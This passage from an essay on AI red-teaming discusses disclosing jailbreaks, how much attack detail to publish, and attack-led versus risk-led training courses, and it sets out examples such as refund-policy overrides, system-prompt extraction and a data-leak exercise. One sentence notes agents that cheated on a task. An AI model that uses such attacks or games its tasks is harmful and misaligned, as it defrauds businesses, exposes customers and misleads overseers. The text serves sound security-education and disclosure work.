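Having a model write the attacks would spare testers from writing abuse, but somebody usually has to check the results, and that person would still have to read the model's replies. Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will make the remaining human work less visible and draw money away from looking after the people who do it. Keeping testers away from insults aimed at their own group may be meant kindly, but it would rule out attacks like those of Kim and colleagues' participants, who drew on slights they had experienced and tried things an outsider might never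 have thought of. It would be better to tell people what the work involves and let them choose, as long as they don't lose pay or future work by refusing.

### Operators of other systems with the same flaw

Suppose the tester finds a message that overrides the shop's refund policy, mostly because of a flaw in the model the shop rents. Hundreds of other businesses may rent the same model. If she tells only the shop, it can protect its own payment tool, but the others will keep losing money.

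Security researchers usually deal with shared flaws through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and the two sides agree on a date for publishing the details, once users can install the fix. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan published a joint guide in July 2026 on how to run coordinated disclosure programmes, including wording for a safe harbour.

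This procedure assumes that a vendor can remove the flaw. The maker of a web server can replace a faulty line of code and send everyone the new version, but a jailbreak usually can't be traced to a line of code. The developer can block the known wording or train the model to refuse, but a reworded version may still work, and the training may make the model refuse innocent requests. Developers also train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' models. An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes jailbreaks that work across all the harmful requests tested as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Open-weight models are even harder to fix, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

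The tester may not know which other systems are vulnerable. She could find out by trying the message on them, but their owners haven't given her permission. It is safer to send the owners the message and let them run the test themselves.

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose every organisation that receives the report has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before a fix is ready. The risk of a leak is then 2% with one recipient and about 45% with 30 (1 − 0.98^30). The tester could start with the few companies that can protect the most people, which here probably means the model provider. The tester could also tell the businesses that rent the model to check their payment tools, but withhold the exact message from them.

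The time it takes to fix a flaw can depend on the kind of flaw. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 that could, in certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. It probably helped that the attack relied partly on conventional software flaws.

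AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters over repeated rounds of testing. Both institutes had OpenAI's cooperation, and AISI had access to versions of the models that the public couldn't use. Their experience is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an unknown student with the same finding.

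AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how to open this process to outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies saw promise in programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that reward people for finding ways around safeguards. According to Professional Security, they also warned that unprepared companies might mishandle the reports. Handling these reports is different from patching a server, because a company needs someone who can reproduce a jailbreak, judge its severity and decide whether to retrain the model.

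Anthropic has set up a disclosure programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. As AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* explains, anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may also report it to other affected vendors. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports, and the programme leaves out jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. AI Frontiers would like a similar channel for those.

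A shared reporting system could save researchers from contacting every vendor separately. In July 2026 Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, open-source software through which anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Researchers often tell only one company about a flaw that affects many, so FLARE-AI is meant to send a single report to everyone who needs to see it. At launch it was a demonstration, delivering reports to just a few organisations that had agreed to take part. Vendors that don't accept the reports won't benefit, so the system depends on more of them joining.

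Easier reporting could also overwhelm AI vendors with slightly different jailbreaks. The July issue of *Policy Pulse* says that the volume of disclosures in the age of AI is overwhelming software maintainers. Vendors could group reports that share a cause, but they might also dismiss a new weakness as a variation on an old one.

The shop may object to disclosure simply because it paid for the test and doesn't want competitors or thieves to learn the result. Most contracts for such tests make the findings confidential. The tester can leave out the shop's name and report only what concerns the model, but she needs permission for that in the contract. If she waits to ask until she has found something serious, the shop will have good reason to refuse.

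### How much of a method to publish

If a tester reports that an assistant granted 11 of 50 forbidden refunds, other researchers need the messages, the model version and the scoring rule to check the result. Without them, owners of similar assistants can't repeat the test, and customers have to trust the shop's claim that it has fixed the problem.

Publication also puts pressure on companies. AI Frontiers argues that disclosure arrangements seem to depend more on outside pressure than on how severe the risk is. It notes that Anthropic set up its cyber programme after Fable 5's abilities reportedly led the US government to suspend access to the model within days of its launch.

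The argument for withholding findings until a fix exists is that attackers may read them too. Some conventional flaws take skill to exploit even after publication, but a jailbreak may only need copying and pasting. A tester who publishes one early may be giving it to people who could not have written it themselves.

The disagreement depends on how much publication speeds up the fix and how much it increases misuse. As a simplified example, suppose a few criminals already use the refund trick ten times a day, and the shop will take 90 days to fix it if nobody else finds out. The shop loses 900 refunds. If the tester publishes everything, misuse rises to 50 a day. The shop then loses 500 refunds if embarrassment makes it finish the fix in ten days, but 1,500 if the fix still takes 30. Publication reduces the damage only if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it increases misuse.

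The case for publishing a flaw is stronger when a company could fix it quickly but is ignoring it, because publication puts pressure on the company to act. When nobody knows how to fix a jailbreak, pressure can do little to speed up a fix, which is a reason not to publish the jailbreak's text. But if criminals already share the text widely, publishing it adds little misuse and lets defenders see the attack they face.

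A tester doesn't have to publish all or nothing:

| What she publishes | What it lets honest readers do | What it gives a thief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The failure and how often it happened | Judge how serious it is and press for a fix | A reason to try the assistant |
| The general kind of attack, the versions tested and the scoring rule | Assess the study and design tests of their own systems | A starting point |
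| The exact messages | Repeat the test and check the fix | A working method, until someone fixes the flaw |

How much to publish also depends on the harm. Kim and colleagues print several of their participants' prompts, which seems reasonable, because the examples help readers judge how participants got the chatbots to express the stereotype, and a bigot gains very little from them.

When a tester has to withhold the messages, an independent body could hold them and repeat the test after the company announces a fix. The body could then publish whether the attack still worked and how many attempts the body made. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could do this for some models, since it already looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. But its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes those collaborations as voluntary, so a developer could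 withdraw if AISI published an embarrassing result.

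## Why practitioner training is framed around finding risks

Teaching red-teaming means giving attack methods to people whose later conduct the teacher can't control. A tester who publishes a study can leave out the exact attack messages, but a teacher usually can't, because learners need working attacks to practise with. Some courses present the subject as finding and measuring risks, and others openly promise to teach people to attack, but learners on both spend much of their time making applications misbehave.

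### The DeepLearning.AI and Giskard course

In 2024 DeepLearning.AI, Andrew Ng's online teaching company, and Giskard, which makes software for testing AI models, released a course called "Red Teaming LLM Applications". A learner who worked through it published the exercises with an outline, also titled *Red Teaming LLM Applications*. The learner describes the course's subject as testing language models and finding weaknesses and potentially harmful outputs in applications that use them. It has five lessons:

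| Lesson | What learners do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Study four kinds of failure, with their causes and possible impact: bias and stereotypes, disclosure of sensitive information, disruption of the service, and hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact |
| 2 | Try out several ways of getting past a model's safeguards by hand |
| 3 | Automate prompt injection with a library of prompts and Giskard's scanning tool |
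| 4 | Use a second model to write hostile inputs and evaluate the application's replies |
| 5 | Carry out a full assessment of a fictitious company's bot |

The final assessment has two rounds. In the first, learners probe the bot for many kinds of weakness, such as offensive replies, leaks and "excessive agency", meaning the bot can do more than its job requires. In the second, they choose one function and exploit it for a malicious purpose, by persuading the bot to refund an order that is no longer eligible.

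Learners therefore do what the fraudster did to the refund assistant, but to an invented company, so nobody loses money. They also search widely for risks before they exploit any, because someone who started with the refund trick might get it working and never check whether the assistant also leaks other customers' orders.

But the outline has no lesson on getting permission, repairing a flaw or checking the repair. The last exercise ends when the bot grants the refund, as a real theft would. A course can evidently be framed around risk from the first lesson and still leave out most of what a tester does after an attack works.

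### Why a teacher might start with risks

Employers pay for tests so that they can fix their applications. They need a report that names the component at fault as well as the message that exploited it, such as one that got the application to issue a refund. Learners who study the causes and impact of failures before trying any attacks should find such a report easier to write.

Knowledge of a risk also stays useful for longer than knowledge of any one attack. The learner who published the Giskard exercises had to update parts of the code for a newer version of a software library. Attack prompts can go out of date too, as developers block known wording. Disclosure of sensitive information will still be a danger when today's prompts have stopped working, even if the shop changes models.

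Teachers can put too much emphasis on lasting knowledge. In *An Offensive Approach to Teaching Information Security*, Dornseif, Gärtner and colleagues (2005) complained that universities' preference for long-term knowledge often produced courses that were too theoretical or out of date. A learner may be able to define "sensitive information disclosure" without knowing how to get an assistant to disclose any. She needs to learn current attacks to recognise the lasting problem in a real application, even if those attacks soon stop working.

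Starting with risks also makes it easier to include people from outside security. A developer or customer-service manager may notice a biased or false answer that a penetration tester would miss. By contrast, OffSec's *AI-300*, a course in attacking AI systems, is for experienced security professionals. Few companies would send their whole development team, since the course takes 50 to 100 hours and costs at least $1,749.

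Another reason for this framing is the hope that learners will get used to staying within limits. A teacher can begin an exercise with a scope document and take marks off anyone who ignores it. However, practice systems are built to be attacked, so they seldom give learners much reason to hold back. Someone who has trained only on such systems has never had to ask who owns the target, even if the course described the work as finding risks rather than attacking. Restraint is therefore the least convincing of these reasons unless the teacher deliberately puts something off limits.

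### Commercial and legal caution

Companies have reasons to frame training around risk apart from any teaching value. A manager may approve a course in "finding risks" more readily than one in breaking into systems. Three of the five lessons in the DeepLearning.AI course use Giskard's software, so the course also introduces potential customers to a product.

Course providers may also worry about the law. Whether supplying attack tools is an offence under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act depends partly on what the supplier believes people will do with them, and calling a file of prompts "risk assessment material" wouldn't change that belief. Checking who enrols might do more to protect the provider.

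The security-training company SANS markets SEC535, a course on using AI in attacks, as training in both attack techniques and risk reduction. Students learn to "Craft Custom AI Generated Malware", while the benefits listed for businesses include reducing the risk from AI-enabled threats. Both descriptions refer to the same lessons, but the first is likely to attract students and the second the employers who pay the fee.

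### The case for teaching attack openly

Supporters of attack-led teaching argue that people who have never attacked a realistic system misjudge how well they have defended their own. SANS promises that *SEC536*, its three-day course on testing AI systems, will put students "in the attacker's seat". It argues that most organisations deploy AI faster than they secure it, and that few ask how the new features look to an attacker. It also argues that accurately imitating real attacks shows an organisation how exposed it really is, and that many vendors' security claims fail under sustained pressure.

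The refund assistant shows why this is persuasive. A developer who has written "never refund orders older than thirty days" in the system instructions may think the rule will be enforced. If she spends an hour getting a practice assistant to break a similar rule, she will probably want the payment tool to check order dates.

Mink's (2009) German dissertation on security teaching, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*, adds that attack exercises motivate students because one hole is enough to show that a system is insecure, while showing that it is secure is much harder. He points out that cryptographers produced very good ciphers only once people were openly studying how to break them, and that carmakers crash cars to make them safer. Both comparisons support attacking things to improve them, but they are less help in deciding how to teach beginners, who aren't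 yet designing systems.

OffSec (2026) lists eleven course modules, most of them about attacking a particular part of an AI system. Students practise finding AI systems on a network without alerting the defenders, which is useful for testing whether the owner's monitoring works. Threat modelling comes tenth, just before a final simulated attack on a company. The Giskard course covers kinds of failure and their impact in its first lesson.

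OffSec's 24-hour exam requires candidates to break into a practice company's systems and document the vulnerabilities. OffSec's press release *Introducing OSAI* (2026) calls the qualification an "antidote to superficial understanding". This is advertising, but a candidate who knew only the vocabulary would struggle to pass a practical exam.

Honesty is another argument for describing the training bluntly. An employer who books a course called "AI risk assessment" may not realise that staff will come back with working attacks. SANS students take home a virtual machine containing every exercise and can run it as often as they like. A blunt course description lets the employer consider whom to send and what rules they should follow afterwards.

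An openly attack-led course can also teach defence. SANS says its course pairs each technique with the design decisions, controls and chances for detection that would have stopped the attack. As described, the course gives more attention to repairs than the outline of the DeepLearning.AI course does. Course titles don't show what learners have to produce at the end, so it helps to ask about that when choosing between courses.

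### FinBot's five attacks and one defence

OWASP's FinBot combines the two approaches. It is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players score by solving security challenges. *FinBot CTF Is Live* (OWASP, 2026) describes a simulated company whose agents sign up suppliers, process invoices and look for fraud. Players attack the agents, and OWASP links the challenges to entries in its published lists of risks, so players can learn the general name for what they have just done.

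*OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) describes a workshop planned for a SANS conference in April. It had six exercises over two 90-minute sessions. The five attack exercises were worth 800 points and the one defence exercise 150, so a participant could skip the defence exercise and still earn 84% of the points. The first exercise counted as solved once an agent revealed its confidential rules.

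The second exercise required more thought. Participants first submitted an invoice with a plain description and saw the agent reject it. They then submitted another from the same supplier, for the same amount, but with more persuasive wording. This is a simple controlled comparison, although one attempt of each kind is too few when an agent's answers vary. The organisers also halved the points for a brute-force jailbreak, which gave participants a reason to understand the agent's weakness.

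In the defence exercise, participants learned to put a control where the damage would happen by setting up a check that examined an agent's request before a tool carried it out. But the rule they had to write blocked the approval of every invoice, including genuine ones. That was a sensible simplification for a 25-minute exercise, though a company using the same rule would soon have complaints from suppliers whose invoices were blocked. Participants would have discovered this problem if they had also had to show that a genuine invoice still went through.

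FinBot has conduct rules too. OWASP's *Meet FinBot*, the page for an earlier demonstration version, permits only ethical, educational use and warns that OWASP monitors and logs all activity. Players must also respect the system's data and other participants, or risk losing access. These rules protect the game, but losing access doesn't stop a player from trying the same attack on a real company.

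### One exercise written two ways

In an invented exercise that could end either way, a practice shop has two fictitious customers, A and B. B's order contains a code for the gate outside his house. The learner logs in as A and talks to the shop's assistant.

The attack-led instructions read, "Get the gate code from customer B's order. You score 100 points when you submit it." The risk-led instructions read, "Find out whether one customer can see another's order. Use 50 new conversations and only customer A's login, then write up what you find, propose a fix and test it."

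Both learners might type exactly the same messages. The first hands in "7316". The second hands in a finding:

| Part of the finding | What the learner writes |
| --- | --- |
| Asset | Other customers' order records, including addresses and gate codes |
| Conditions | An ordinary customer login, on version 4 of the assistant. The customer claims to be collecting a parcel for a neighbour. |
| Failure rate | 9 of 50 new conversations (18%) |
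| Impact | A customer could learn where a stranger lives and how to get through the gate. |
| Fix | Make the order tool check the login and return only that customer's orders. |
| Retest | The tool refused every request for B's order from A's login, including requests sent to it directly. A could still see her own order. |

The gate code proves that the attack worked once. At a failure rate of 18%, a learner would need between five and six attempts on average to get it, and at 1% she would need about 100. She would score the same 100 points in either case, so the shop couldn't judge from the scoreboard how serious the weakness is.

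The first learner also knows that there is a flaw, because the organiser put it there. A working tester doesn't know whether there is one, and must decide when she has looked hard enough to report that she found nothing. A learner can hand in "no leaks in 50 conversations" as a result in the risk-led exercise, but it earns no points in the other.

Rewarding learners only for finding the secret may also tempt those who get stuck to look where they shouldn't, as OpenAI's agents did. Human learners have more to lose and usually know when they are cheating, so the agents' behaviour is only a reason to watch for the same problem in people.

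The attack-led version has practical advantages. A computer can check a gate code instantly for thousands of players, but a person has to read each finding and judge whether the proposed fix makes sense. A weak learner could also fill in all six rows with plausible phrases without having attacked anything. The obvious compromise is to have learners submit the finding as their finished work and the code as evidence of the attack, if the school has the resources to mark the findings.

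### Does attack-led teaching produce better defenders?

Kranch (2019), of the US Military Academy, makes the strongest claim for attack-led teaching. In *Why You Should Start with the Offense*, he argues that attack techniques are the best way to teach cybersecurity, even to future defenders. He compared textbooks, commercial courses and competitions with established lists of the field's core concepts to see how much each covers.

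Of the 116 concepts Kranch compared, defence teaching covered 110 and attack teaching covered 103, with 97 common to both. Attack teaching was ahead on depth, as the main way of covering 32 concepts, compared with 13 for defence. Kranch concludes that either approach can teach most of the subject, and bases his preference for attack on motivation, resilience and the habit of continuing to learn.

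He analysed course content, so his count doesn't show what students learned. He also left out 19 concepts, including communication, legal aspects and documentation, because a teacher could add them to either kind of course. That was reasonable for his question, but a tester needs those subjects to get permission and write a usable finding, so his figures don't show which approach better prepares people for that part of the job.

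The evidence on motivation is also less decisive than it looks, because students may have been responding to the game more than to the attacking. Kranch cites a review of 24 studies, all of which found that game-like teaching made students more engaged. But defence can be a game too, and he describes competitions in which teams protect a network against attackers.

In 2007, Mink ran an experiment on two three-day courses in Aachen. More than 100 people applied for the 48 places. He sorted those he accepted by what they already knew, then randomly assigned them to attack-led or defence-led exercises. About 40 took part. Both groups heard the same lectures but did different exercises. In the lesson on malicious software, for instance, the attack-led group installed extra examples, while the defence-led group practised searching for them.

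At the end, everyone had to secure a computer on which Mink had planted twelve flaws, and to complete three configuration tasks. The attack-led group scored an average of 6.11 points out of 15 and the defence-led group 5.70, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.529). Based on his confidence intervals for the two averages, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 points in favour of defence to 1.7 in favour of attack, so the experiment was too small to tell whether either approach was better.

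The attack-led group improved more on the written test than the defence-led group. Both began with just under 20 points out of 41. The attack-led group rose to about 28, a gain of 43.85%, and the defence-led group to about 25, a gain of 27.88%. But Mink applied his significance test only to the practical exam, which he considered the more important measure.

Several problems with the experiment favoured the attack-led group. The defence-led course ran first, and computer crashes delayed its lectures and shortened its exercises. By the time the attack-led course ran the following week, the teachers had learned to prevent the delays and were giving better lectures. The same three people taught both groups, but they knew what the experiment was meant to show.

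Mink also found it hard to separate the two approaches. He couldn't devise a sensible attack exercise for firewalls or a separate defence exercise for web applications, so both groups did the same work on those subjects. Administrators also use many of the same tools as attackers. For a repeat of the experiment in 2008, he made password-cracking an attack exercise, even though defenders do it to find weak passwords. Because the two approaches overlapped so much, his experiment may be weak evidence about courses that differ more sharply.

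The best approach may depend on experience. Students who already knew a lot about security scored 6.82 after the attack-led course and 5.96 after the other course, while those who knew little scored almost the same on both (5.41 and 5.45). This would fit a market in which OffSec teaches professionals and gentler courses teach developers, but the pattern could easily be due to chance (p = 0.489).

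*Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) reports "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach" in its abstract. The English abstract of Mink's earlier dissertation reported a similar tendency but added that the difference wasn't significant enough to support a conclusion. Citing the 2010 abstract as proof that attack-led teaching works would therefore overstate the evidence.

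Huber and Kohlegger (2025) studied a related question, whether practical exercises improve a theoretical lesson on SQL injection. Both FinBot and the DeepLearning.AI course are practical, so evidence that practice helps wouldn't favour either framing. In *Effecting mobile security awareness and interest in cybersecurity*, Poe and Chattopadhyay (2024) used attack-based lessons with school pupils and noted that there had been little research on such lessons in mobile security. None of these studies tested a course on AI.

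### Effects on conduct

A skilled tester can still do harm if she ignores the scope, but there is even less evidence about how training affects behaviour. Mink asked his students how they protected their own computers. After the course, 36% of the attack-led group (roughly eight people) thought their own system was insecure, compared with 14% of the defence-led group (roughly three). Mink warned that there is often a wide gap between knowing about security and acting on it. Before the course, 85% of all his students said that protecting their system was important, but only about 30% encrypted data, updated their software regularly or backed up important files.

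His 2008 repeat was more relevant because he asked students, among other things, whether a person may check a website for security flaws without being hired to do so, which is what the student did to the refund assistant. Students answered anonymously, using codes that let him compare each person's answers over time. He had not finished analysing the answers when he submitted his dissertation. Even honest answers would have shown only what students believed was allowed, which may differ from what they would do when tempted.

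*Security awareness training through experiencing the adversarial* (2023) describes a study of 34 participants in which training from the attacker's perspective showed promise in motivating people to follow security policies. This is some evidence against the fear that playing the attacker makes people careless about rules. But the study was about computer users, and trained testers face different temptations.

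### How much skill attackers still need

The danger of teaching a stranger to attack depends partly on what they could already do with an AI model's help. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, compares attacks in which a person guides a model with attacks by autonomous agents. Both approaches reduced, but did not eliminate, the expertise an attacker needed. The agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity that defenders could notice, while attacks guided by a person could be quieter.

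These results differ from those in the first edition, for which OWASP (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude on five hacking tasks. The DeepSeek models it ran locally failed even the preliminary ones. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports something similar to the new findings for much stronger models. People who tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models in real settings found that the models might still need significant human expertise to work well. That article is from May, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber nine days after OWASP's new guide, so people with access to the newest models may need less skill than either source suggests.

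If skill still matters, trained defenders are still needed despite the models, but a good course can also make a malicious student more dangerous, so schools are right to consider whom they admit. Part of that skill is checking a model's work, as GTG-1002's operators discovered. Students get good practice at this when a course has them repeat an attack, count the failures and work out what caused them. The same practice would help a malicious student, so teaching students to write findings isn't enough to make a course safe.

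### A comparison that would settle the matter

A useful experiment would separate what a course is called from what its learners hand in, because existing courses mix the two. Researchers could randomly assign learners to four versions of the same course:

| | Learners hand in a captured secret | Learners hand in a finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The course talks about attacking | Version 1 | Version 2 |
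| The course talks about finding risks | Version 3 | Version 4 |

All four versions would teach the same techniques, use the same practice system and last the same number of hours. They would run at the same time so that no group got the teachers' first attempt. Learners would then test an unfamiliar application that contained planted flaws but had a few parts without any. Examiners who didn't know which version a learner had taken would count the flaws found and the false alarms. They would give each report to a developer who hadn't seen the application, and record whether the developer could reproduce the failure and fix it without breaking anything else.

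To measure conduct, the researchers could state in the scope that testers must not use any login they find, leave a working login in an order note, and record who uses it. They could also show each learner what appears to be a real customer's record and time how long the learner takes to stop. Learners would have to agree beforehand to monitoring and some deception, and the researchers would explain the deception afterwards. A second test six months later, with a new model and new attacks, would show whether knowledge of risks outlasts knowledge of tricks.

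Mink's results allow a rough estimate of how many learners this would take. Individual scores in his practical exam had a standard deviation of roughly 2.1 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.1 / 1)², or 69, learners in each group. Mink had about 20. To detect a difference as small as the 0.41 points he observed, researchers would need more than 400 in each group.

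Misconduct would be harder to study because it is probably less common. If 10% of one group used the forbidden login and 5% of the other did, researchers would need about 430 learners in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Few classrooms are that large, but online courses can be. OWASP might be able to run much of the experiment on FinBot, which already has attack and defence exercises and a stated policy of logging players' actions.

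If learners who wrote up their findings found as many flaws as those who didn't, and gave developers better reports, the extra marking would be worthwhile. If the wording made no difference to skill or conduct, schools could describe the attacks they teach as plainly as SANS does.
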